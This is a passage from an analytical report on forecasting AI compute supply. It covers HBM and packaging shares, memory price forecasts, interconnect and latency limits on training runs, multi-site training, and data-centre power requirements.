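Nvidia's two Blackwell racks come close to providing this test, because GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as GB200 but does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast. SemiAnalysis ran GLM 5.3, a model with 744 billion weights, on both racks, using replayed coding-agent sessions and a speed of 135 tokens per second for each user. GB300 produced 16,586 tokens per second per chip, only 17% more than GB200's 14,234.

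Arithmetic was therefore not the main limit in that test, unless most of the work was in 8-bit format, where GB300 is no faster. GB300 also has about 1.5 times as much memory capacity, so its 17% advantage may not come entirely from faster arithmetic. The result applies to agents that need fast replies. A slower target would allow larger batches, which would probably increase GB300's advantage. At 135 tokens a second, GB200 was 7% cheaper per token, so the extra arithmetic speed did not pay for itself.

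## Forecasting the supply of memory and chip packaging

An AI chip gets its memory bandwidth from the HBM stacks beside its processor, so the bandwidth of new chips depends on how many stacks memory makers can produce and how fast each one is. A Rubin GPU, for example, has eight stacks that each supply 2.4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) names only three HBM suppliers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

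A factory must also join the memory stacks to the processor. In this step, called advanced packaging, it mounts both on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does this for nearly all leading AI chips with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC also makes the processor dies, which the industry calls logic.

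### From chip sales to shares of world supply

No company publishes how much of the world's HBM or packaging goes into AI chips. Epoch AI estimated it for four designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, in five steps:

1. Take the number of chips of each type sold in each quarter.
2. Move part of that number back in time, because a factory uses the HBM and packaging about eight weeks before the sale. Two-thirds of the use goes into the previous quarter.
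3. Add chips that factories built but nobody had yet bought. These include 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s that US export rules left unsold in 2025.
4. Multiply by the parts in each chip, allowing for yield, the share of units that work. A package that fails takes its processor and memory with it.
5. Divide by the world's supply of each part.

For HBM, the fourth step is

spending on HBM = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

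Forecasters also have to estimate world supply from indirect evidence. For HBM, Epoch AI used Micron's figures for the size of the market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging, it drew straight lines between analysts' estimates of TSMC's year-end capacity. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue by an estimated price per wafer, the silicon disc from which factories cut chips. Nvidia's estimated share of packaging in 2025 is 377,000 wafers out of about 640,000, or 59%.

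Epoch AI's headline result is that the four designers used over 90% of HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic production. The more detailed version of the study gives about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for advanced logic. Small differences are expected because the two versions assume different manufacturing delays.

Few products except AI chips use HBM or CoWoS, so AI designers would buy most of the output even in a glut, and their 90% share does not prove a shortage. Better evidence is that all three HBM makers had sold out, and that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. AI designers' low share of logic wafers does show that they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious limit as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

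### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

The quarterly figures show the shortage moving from packaging to memory within a year.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS capacity | Four designers' share of HBM by value |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging constraint eased because TSMC nearly doubled its capacity during 2025. Memory supply tightened partly because each chip now uses more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and a B300, the later Blackwell chip, has 288.

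Another cause of the jump in HBM share in early 2025 was the end of Chinese stockpiling. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. Once those purchases stopped, the four designers' share rose by 21 percentage points, although their spending on HBM rose only about 15%. The 97% figure also depends on Epoch AI's decision to assign most of Nvidia's year-end inventory to that quarter.

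Memory also became a larger share of the cost of a chip. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of component spending in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Uncertainty about HBM's cost gives ranges of 48–56% and 60–67%, which would overlap only if the cost estimates for every other component were also wrong in the least favourable direction. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

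In the second half of 2025 the shortage spread to DRAM, the ordinary working memory in servers, PCs and phones. HBM consists of stacked DRAM dies, so both products compete for the same wafers. AI CERTs, a training company whose figures should be treated with some caution, says HBM needs nearly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM. If so, making one more gigabyte of HBM would mean making almost three fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory.

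Demand for DDR5 can also raise the price of HBM. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 HBM purchases in May 2025, when buyers could still push prices below the 2025 level. Large cloud companies then built up their stocks of DDR5, and DDR5 became so profitable that HBM prices had to rise for HBM to keep its share of the wafers.

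In October 2025, customers with supply contracts paid $8.70 for a DDR5 chip that holds 16 gigabits. By September 2026 they were paying $48, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80% of its third-quarter revenue, based on figures from *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026).

Prices like these can limit AI computing even if operators can get all the memory they order. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, put memory at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total spending rising 50% between the two years. On those figures, their spending on everything else would fall by about 9% in 2027. A forecaster who assumes that compute per dollar will keep improving at its recent rate should check whether higher memory prices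 have already cancelled the gain.

### Forecasting from plants

The output of a memory industry is roughly

gigabytes per year = wafers per year × share of wafers used for HBM × gigabytes per wafer × yield

The number of wafers made per year depends mainly on plants that companies have already announced. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* says new plants take at least two years to build and equip. A plant started after December 2026 will therefore add no wafers before the end of 2028, so a forecaster can list almost all the plants that will matter until then.

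Kang Kyung-soo of the research firm Counterpoint expects new plants from SK Hynix and Micron to add output from 2027, and expansions at Samsung and the Chinese maker CXMT to follow in 2028, according to 황 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026]"2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*. SK Hynix also broke ground on a plant in Indiana in August 2026, which it expects to make the state an important HBM base by 2030, according to 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026).

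In this invented example, makers have capacity for 100,000 HBM wafers a month. They open a plant that adds 30,000 wafers a month in 2028 and another 30,000 in 2029. Better designs and yields raise the output of each wafer by 10% a year.

| Year | Wafers a month | Output (2026 = 100) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100,000 | 100 | |
| 2027 | 100,000 | 110 | 1.10× |
| 2028 | 130,000 | 157 | 1.43× |
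| 2029 | 160,000 | 213 | 1.35× |
| 2030 | 160,000 | 234 | 1.10× |

An exponential curve through the first two years predicts 133 for 2029, 38% too low. One drawn from 2027 to 2029 predicts 296 for 2030, 27% too high. Both use correct growth rates for their periods, but neither accounts for when the next plant opens.

The same problem occurs with real data. Epoch AI puts the global HBM market at $2.5 billion, $3.5 billion, $4.9 billion and $7.5 billion in the four quarters of 2024. An exponential fit to those figures gives $31 billion for the last quarter of 2025, and a linear fit gives $13.6 billion. The estimate for that quarter is $11.2 billion, after a 13% drop in early 2025. Part of the forecast error comes from the Chinese stockpiling, which inflated the last point in the fit.

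Analysts' estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity have midpoints of 14,500, 37,500 and 70,000 wafers a month for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. An exponential fit to these midpoints gives 162,000 for the end of 2026, and a linear fit gives 96,000. The linear fit falls within the 90,000 to 110,000 that analysts expect, but it also implies that TSMC had no CoWoS capacity in mid-2023, when Nvidia was already selling H100s, which use CoWoS. The smooth rise within each year isn't evidence for the linear fit either, because Epoch AI filled in the monthly figures itself.

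Higher yield can raise output without a new plant. If a stack has 12 layers of memory and each layer survives assembly 98% of the time, 78% of stacks work. Raising each layer's survival rate to 99% increases the share of working stacks to 89%, so the same wafers produce 13% more HBM. Such gains are hard for outsiders to forecast because makers rarely publish yields, and a new generation of HBM can reverse the gains.

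The forecaster then has to convert gigabytes into compute. Rubin has the same 288 gigabytes as a B300 but about 3.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. If a new generation brings similar gains every two years, memory makers need to ship only about 1.3 times as many gigabytes each year for arithmetic capacity to grow 2.5× a year. For bandwidth to grow 2.5× a year, they need to ship 1.6 times as many. The bandwidth target is safer for planning because decode depends on bandwidth. AI CERTs quotes a TrendForce figure of about 20% a year for growth in total DRAM demand. Both shipment growth rates are well above that, so memory makers would have to keep moving wafers from other products to HBM.

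### The forecasts of late 2026

Forecasters mostly agree that memory supply will stay tight in 2027 but disagree about later years. The table adds two recent forecasts to those from SK Hynix and Counterpoint. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast, and TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reports the one from the brokerage GF Securities. Herbst reports the forecast from Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules.

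| Forecaster | Forecast | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | The shortage could last through 2030 | HBM and other memory chips |
| Team Group | The worst period runs to mid-2027, with balance no earlier than the second half of 2028 | Memory modules |
| TrendForce | Price rises shrink during 2027 and stop in its second half, and prices fall in 2028 | Market research |
| Counterpoint | Prices steady until the end of 2027, then fall 20–30% in 2028 | Market research |
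| GF Securities | Prices halve in 2028, or fall by up to 75% in the extreme case | Stock research and trading |

The two companies that sell memory expect the longest shortages, and both gain if customers believe them, because a buyer who expects years of scarcity signs a long contract at a high price. SK Hynix has such agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺，供不应求或持续至2030年后* (杨) reports that its chief executive called 2027 the tightest year ever just after the company raised $26.5 billion from American investors. The same article describes the contracts as a hedge against future oversupply, which suggests the company is less certain of a long shortage than its public forecast implies.

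Forecasts of a glut help buyers and investors who have bet against memory shares. A cloud company can cite a forecast of falling prices in 2028 as a reason to refuse a long contract now, and the investors profit if others sell. Research firms have no direct stake in the price, but their record is poor. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) raised its forecast for that quarter's DRAM price increase from 8–13% to 18–23%. By late November it expected 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) then raised the forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 55–60% to 90–95%. The midpoints of the first forecasts for each quarter imply a rise of 74% over the two quarters, and the midpoints of the latest ones imply 184%.

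TrendForce missed by that much within a quarter, so its forecast for 2028 deserves a very wide range. Its forecasts during the upswing were all too low, as happens when a forecaster expects a boom to fade, and that could be happening again. But TrendForce has new reasons for caution. Some cloud companies cut their orders for server memory in late 2026, although other companies quickly bought the DRAM this freed, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Kang expects growth in big technology companies' capital spending to fall close to zero in 2028, because they already spend more than 80% of their operating cash flow on it.

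The forecasts also conflict less than their headlines suggest, because memory can stay expensive even after a large fall in price. If the DDR5 chip fell 30% from its September 2026 price, it would still cost almost four times as much as in October 2025. Even after a 75% fall, it would be 38% more expensive than in October 2025. Kang calls the expected fall a return to normal rather than a glut, as makers send more memory to phones and cars again.

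These price forecasts also mainly cover ordinary DRAM. A surplus there would free wafers for HBM, but makers would still need equipment and working processes for stacking the dies. I therefore expect the HBM shortage to last through 2027 and ease during 2028, with a real chance that it continues into 2029 if AI spending does not slow. When it ends depends more on demand than on supply, because companies have already announced nearly all the plants that can add output before 2029.

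### Boom and bust

Memory shortages have often ended in gluts. Most memory chips are commodities, so a buyer can replace one maker's chip with another's, and the price swings with small differences between supply and demand. High prices lead every maker to build new plants at once, and the plants open together two or more years later, whatever demand is by then.

Suppose the market needs 30% more output, and each of three makers hopes to win half of that growth. Each builds a plant that adds 15%, for a total of 45%. Supply then exceeds demand by about 12%, even though demand grew as forecast. If demand grew only 10%, the surplus would be 32%. A plant costs billions of dollars whether or not it runs, so makers tend to keep producing and accept lower prices.

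In the memory market's last bust, inventories reached 31 weeks in the first quarter of 2023, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*, which says conditions returned to normal by 2024. In December 2024, TrendForce still expected DRAM prices to fall in early 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Even Including HBM... Overall DRAM Prices May Drop Up to 5%*, but the market was severely short before the end of 2025.

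Herbst reports that Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new plants to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and warns that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, and Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, also warn of a possible glut. SK Hynix plans to spend at least $30 billion on capacity in 2026, up from about $23 billion in 2025.

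Several things could make this cycle milder. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* points to long-term supply agreements. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market* notes that most HBM is not a commodity, because makers design and test it for particular customers' chips. IDC (2026) finds that the big producers have deliberately held back volume to protect their profits.

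These are good reasons to expect a smaller bust, but no fall in demand has tested them yet. Contracts do not always hold, even in a boom. Team Group's chief executive says the company has supply contracts but cannot get enough volume, and pays 30% to 50% more on the open market. Buyers would have a similar motive to get out of their contracts if market prices fell far below the contract prices.

A glut would help AI developers at first by making memory cheap and plentiful, but it could also cause the next shortage. After prices collapse, makers hesitate to build plants, and a plant they postpone in 2028 cannot supply HBM in 2030 or 2031. A forecast that runs to the early 2030s should therefore include at least one swing from glut to shortage, even though no one can reliably predict when it will happen.

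## Links between chips and the limits on one training run

Memory and packaging plants determine how many AI chips exist, but a company that owns enough chips still has to make them work together on one model. A single H100 running at 40% of its 8-bit speed would need about 20,000 years to do the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips, which must exchange results at every step.

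### What travels between chips

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and calculate gradients, the proposed changes to each weight that would reduce the error. The chips then update the weights and start the next batch, so each step depends on the one before.

A model's weights are arranged in layers, and each layer processes the output of the previous one. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide this work among chips.

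| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the batch | Gradients, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few whole layers | Results, where one group's layers end and the next group's begin |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the weight groups in a model that uses only part of its weights for each token | Results for each token, sent to the group that handles it |

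Large runs combine these methods. In data parallelism, each copy of the model receives about two numbers per weight at every step. For a model with a trillion weights and 16-bit gradients, that is 4 terabytes. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs can receive 3.6 terabytes per second from outside, so a rack holding one copy of the model would need a little over a second for each exchange.

Adding chips increases the data movement required per operation. We can picture the multiplication one chip does as a cube, with arithmetic proportional to its volume and data movement proportional to its surface. If eight chips share the cube, each gets an eighth of the volume but a quarter of the surface, so data movement per operation doubles.

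### Bandwidth and latency

A link's latency is the time a message takes to arrive. The cloud company WhiteFiber has joined two sites with 83 kilometres of fibre. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an advertisement for the system, gives a bandwidth of 136 terabits per second and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light in glass takes 0.83 milliseconds to travel the 166-kilometre round trip, so nearly all the delay comes from distance. Adding parallel fibres would raise the bandwidth but not shorten the delay. Hollow fibre, in which light travels through air, could cut the delay by about a third.

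Inside a building, switches and software cause most of the communication delay. A message between two servers takes about a microsecond (a millionth of a second), and a combined exchange among the eight GPUs of one server takes about ten. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has to span several buildings, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), and each extra switch a message passes through significantly increases the delay between GPUs.

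Forecasters need to separate bandwidth limits from latency limits because adding chips doesn't raise total output when latency is the limit. When bandwidth is the limit, doubling the number of chips and links still raises total output by 60% to 70%, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimates of how efficiency falls.

### The latency wall

Some parts of training must happen one after another, however many chips there are. The chips work through the layers in order, then go back through them to calculate the gradients, and they cannot start the next batch until they have updated the weights. The shortest possible training time is therefore

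time = delay per layer × number of layers × (training tokens ÷ tokens per batch)

Epoch AI's 2024 report counts eight multiplications per layer in each step, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Each one takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including the exchange among GPUs in the same server, so the delay is about 110 microseconds per layer.

Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. Each gradient is an estimate based on a sample of text. Once the sample is large enough to show which way each weight should move, more text adds little. The critical batch size is the size beyond which larger batches stop helping much. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation, which other researchers proposed in 2018:

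progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

A batch one-tenth of the critical size makes 9% of the greatest possible progress per step. Doubling that batch raises the figure to 17%, which cuts the number of steps almost in half. At ten times the critical size, doubling the batch raises progress only from 91% to 95%, though it doubles the arithmetic per step.

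Epoch AI assumes a batch of 60 million tokens, the rumoured size for GPT-4. It also assumes 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for efficient training known as Chinchilla scaling, and 6 operations per weight for each token. The number of layers grows slowly with the size of the model. With a delay of 120 microseconds per layer and a limit of nine months, the calculation goes as follows:

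- The largest model that can finish has about 660 trillion weights and 880 layers.
- It trains on 660 trillion × 20 = 1.3 × 10^16 tokens, which is 220 million batches.
- Each batch takes at least 880 × 120 microseconds, or 0.106 seconds, so all of them take 270 days.
- The run uses 6 × 660 trillion × 1.3 × 10^16 = 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

Epoch AI rounds the model up to 700 trillion weights and gets a limit of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. This estimate is optimistic because such a run would need exchanges between servers as well as within them. In Epoch AI's example of 300 million H100s, the delay rises to 400 microseconds per layer, and the limit falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. After allowing for uncertainty and for larger batches in larger models, Epoch AI estimates that latency limits a training run to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP.

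In this calculation, halving the delay or doubling the batch roughly triples the cap. Engineers can cut the delay by connecting servers directly or by closely linking chips in larger groups. Meta modified its communication software for Llama 3.1 and reported saving tens of microseconds per exchange. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut in delay is about the most that technology similar to today's allows.

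The critical batch size is harder to forecast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect it to grow as the sixth root of training compute, so a 10,000-fold rise in compute would increase it about 5-fold. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found growth close to the cube root, which would mean an increase of about 20-fold. A 2025 study that Epoch AI cites found growth with the square root of the training data. If data and model size grow together, that is the fourth root of compute, and the increase would be about 10-fold.

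### When data movement slows the chips

Limited bandwidth can waste chip time long before a run reaches the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs and looked for the size at which chips fell below 80% of the speed that a single GPU can sustain. With H100s, this happened at 2 × 10^28 FLOP for models that use all their weights for every token, and at 7 × 10^28 for models that use only some. The abstract rounds the limit to 10^28. A simpler formula in the paper, for the size at which exchanging data takes as long as the arithmetic, also gives 2 × 10^28.

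These figures are for servers of eight H100s, each able to receive 0.4 terabytes per second from the others. The simulation assumes that no chip ever fails, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. The formula also assumes 100 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens.

Newer hardware raises the limit to about 3 × 10^29 if we put a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs into the formula in place of the eight-GPU server. A larger group can take a larger piece of each multiplication, which needs less outside data per operation. This estimate is probably too high, because better links raise the limit less in the simulation than in the formula. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph gave every H100 in the cluster a connection as fast as those within a server, about nine times the bandwidth, the simulated limit rose only to 4 × 10^29.

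The batch size matters at least as much. The formula's limit rises with the square of the batch size, so using 60 million tokens instead of 4 million would multiply the limit by 225, to more than 4 × 10^30. If the batch grows at the rate DeepSeek's researchers found, the simulated limit reaches 3 × 10^33, which the paper describes as rather optimistic. The 2 × 10^28 figure therefore marks the point where a particular 2024 setup becomes inefficient. Companies can go beyond it by accepting lower efficiency, until latency stops them at about 2 × 10^31 on the paper's assumptions.

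### Training across several sites

Companies spread training over several sites mainly because one site may not get enough power. They can use data parallelism between sites, so that the sites exchange gradients only once per step. Tensor parallelism over long distances would be far slower. If a model with 100 layers made eight exchanges per layer over WhiteFiber's 83-kilometre link, each step would include at least 0.7 seconds of waiting.

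Epoch AI's 2024 report imagined a very long network, an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop joining the main US data-centre regions. Each exchange needs two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds. In 300 days, latency alone would allow 240 million steps and a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The time to send the gradients also depends on bandwidth:

time per exchange = 16 bits × number of weights ÷ bandwidth + 0.11 seconds

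The table gives this formula's results for a 300-day run with batches of 60 million tokens. It assumes that the exchanges take up the whole 300 days and that the chips do their arithmetic at the same time.

| Bandwidth between neighbouring sites | Largest model (weights) | Time per exchange | Run size (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 terabits per second, one 2024 switch | 16 trillion | 5 seconds | 3 × 10^28 |
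| 4 petabits per second | 126 trillion | 0.6 seconds | 2 × 10^30 |
| 20 petabits per second | 250 trillion | 0.3 seconds | 8 × 10^30 |

Epoch AI projected bandwidths of 4 to 20 petabits (4,000 to 20,000 terabits) per second by 2030, based on 8 to 32 switches per connection and steady improvement in each switch. It concluded that these bandwidths would allow training runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The formula above gives about 3 × 10^29 FLOP for a two-month run at 4 petabits per second, which matches the bottom of that range.

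Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a plan to connect 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern US with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4. The model would have 72 trillion weights, and links of 6 petabits per second would transfer its gradients in about 190 milliseconds, plus 24 milliseconds of latency. Each batch would take 4.8 seconds to process, so these exchanges would lengthen the run by less than 5% even if computing paused during them. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

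The plan depends on a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, a size Epoch AI extrapolated from small experiments. DeepSeek V3 used at most 63 million. If that were the largest useful batch, the run would need about 17 times as many steps, and each would have 0.27 seconds for arithmetic. Data exchanges at 6 petabits per second would then take 80% as long as the arithmetic, so the sites would need much more bandwidth or would have to overlap the exchanges with the arithmetic almost perfectly.

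Simulations in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) show that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce that overlap and leave GPUs idle. Epoch AI's estimate for its plan depends on long steps but not on overlap. The 10-millisecond round trip over 1,000 kilometres is 0.2% of a five-second step but 10% of a 0.1-second one.

Sites can also exchange gradients less often. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains on its own for a while before combining results with the others, so their copies of the model drift slightly apart. This saves a lot of bandwidth, but developers have yet to show that it works as well for the largest models. Without such methods, ordinary internet links are far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 over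 home connections would take 5,000 years. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Erdil says that training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible, though several small data centres might manage it.

### Links that companies have built or announced

Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, which Epoch AI suspects were close together. In May 2025, Nvidia tested this method with a model of 340 billion weights, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The test is good evidence that the method works over such distances, but the model was far smaller than today's largest.

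In November 2025, Microsoft announced a larger system that joins data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 kilometres apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated AI network and more than 120,000 miles of new fibre across the US in a year. Microsoft built the network partly because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of a single site. A signal takes at least 11 milliseconds to travel between the two sites and back. Microsoft says the sites can work on a single job, but the announcement doesn't show that it has trained a leading model this way.

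Meta has published the highest bandwidth figure. Its Prometheus cluster in Ohio will draw one gigawatt and spans several buildings in one region. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives 16 to 48 petabits per second as an example of the capacity between a pair of regions in such networks. The top of that range is more than twice the highest value in Epoch AI's projection for 2030, 20 petabits per second, although that projection was for much longer distances. Chips in different regions still cannot all communicate at full speed, because the networks within each region can typically send 4.5 times as much data as the connecting layer accepts from them. Meta plans to spread AI work over regions hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

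Switch bandwidth has grown at the low end of Epoch AI's projected rate. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes Meta's new switch, which carries 102.4 terabits per second, twice as much as the previous generation. Epoch AI's 2024 example carried 51.2, so bandwidth doubled in about two years, or grew 1.4× a year. At that rate, a 2030 switch would carry about 410 terabits per second, close to the bottom of the projected range of 380 to 850. But Meta reached a high total bandwidth by using many switches at once, so slower progress in each switch is not a serious obstacle.

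### How far away the limits are

Grok 4, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was the largest known training run when Epoch AI published its 10-gigawatt plan. The table projects growth from that figure at the recent rate of 5× a year, and at 2.9× a year, which would be the rate if runs stopped getting longer.

| Limit | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Date at 5× a year | Date at 2.9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
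| H100 clusters become inefficient | 2 × 10^28 | 40 | Late 2027 | Around the end of 2028 |
| Links between sites, low 2030 projection | 3 × 10^29 | 600 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Latency wall, low estimate | 3 × 10^30 | 6,000 | Late 2030 | Late 2033 |
| Latency wall, high estimate | 10^32 | 200,000 | Early 2033 | Around the end of 2036 |

The 2027 date is probably too early, because developers training such a model would use newer racks than the H100 servers in the simulation. Even as computing gets cheaper, cost is likely to limit a single run before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the H100 rental prices of September 2024.

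### Reinforcement learning and parallel runs

All these limits apply to runs in which every chip waits for the others, as in pre-training. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers increasingly use after pre-training, needs much less communication. Most of the work is generating attempts at a task, such as pieces of code, which a program then scores. Chips can generate attempts independently, at different sites, and send back only the text and the scores. A 10,000-token attempt takes up about 40 kilobytes.

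The generating sites also need updated copies of the weights during training. WhiteFiber's link could send Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes in about 30 milliseconds, which is negligible if each round of attempts lasts minutes. Synthetic data, or training text written by a model, is equally easy to produce at separate sites. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to generating attempts and synthetic data, and it based its plan on pure pre-training because that is the hardest test.

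Reinforcement learning has its own delays because a model writes each attempt one token at a time. An attempt of 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second takes about 17 minutes. If every update waited for a new round of attempts, 100 days would allow only about 8,600 updates. Developers can avoid much of this waiting by letting some chips keep generating attempts with slightly old weights while others calculate the update. Calculating the update still needs fast links, and the critical batch size still limits it.

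Companies also run many experiments at once, and each can stay at a single site. Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture* reports that Microsoft can move pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic-data jobs among its linked sites. A company with ten sites could therefore use all its chips productively even if the links between them were too slow for a joint run. The latency wall limits the size of any single model a company can train, so a forecaster should not use it to cap the company's total demand for chips or power.

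## Power needed and power that can be supplied

A company can spread its work over many runs and sites, but every chip it switches on needs electricity. To judge whether power will be a limit, a forecaster first works out how many gigawatts the planned computing will draw, then separately estimates how many gigawatts power plants, grids and equipment makers can deliver by the same date.

### From chips to gigawatts

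The calculation starts with a chip's power rating, roughly the most it can draw continuously, and adds the equipment around it. For a chip rated at 1,000 watts, the rest of its server and the switches that connect servers take about another 1,100 watts. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add about 400, so the site needs 2,500 watts. Epoch AI took this multiplier of 2.5 from a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 racks and applies it to all AI chips. The split between 1,100 and 400 assumes that a whole site draws 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses that ratio by default for operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others.

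IT power is the power for a site's computing equipment, and facility power is the power for the whole site. The 96 AI sites that Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026 had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. A forecaster who compares one site's IT power with another's facility power can mistake the difference for growth of 20% to 50%.

The estimate of 30 gigawatts for all AI chips at the end of 2025 comes from multiplying the chips' total power rating by 2.5. Elsewhere, Epoch AI describes a site's draw as roughly twice the total rating of its chips, which would give 24 gigawatts. Both figures assume that every chip sold is running at full power. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were operating, because chips take time to install. Sites also draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because chips are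 sometimes idle and need maintenance.

On these figures, the chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 1,500 watts of facility power per H100-equivalent, though individual sites vary widely.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | IT watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 850 |
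| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 830 |

Amazon's site draws the most power but has less compute than two others, probably because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there. Nvidia's design for a Rubin site needs only about 280 watts of facility power per H100-equivalent. Converting a forecast from H100-equivalents to gigawatts therefore requires an assumption about which chips companies will buy.

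### A six-gigawatt training run

For a single training run, the power needed is

power = compute ÷ (run time × achieved FLOP/s per watt of facility power)

Epoch AI's 2024 report on scaling applied this to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. The chips must have averaged about 41% of their rated 16-bit speed to finish in that time. Epoch AI allowed 1,700 watts for each H100, including its share of the site's other power use, which gives a total of 27 megawatts.

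The researchers then scaled the run to 2030:

1. If training compute kept growing about 4× a year, the largest run would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1.
2. Chips would do about four times as many operations per watt, at the long-run rate of 1.28× a year.
3. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would halve the power again.
4. Runs would last three times as long, after growing 20% a year, and so spread the work over more days.
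5. These savings multiply to 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives 208, and 208 × 27 megawatts is 5.7 gigawatts, which Epoch AI rounds to 6.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as published.

| Assumption changed | Power in 2030 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 |
| Operations per watt grow 1.40× a year | 3.0 |
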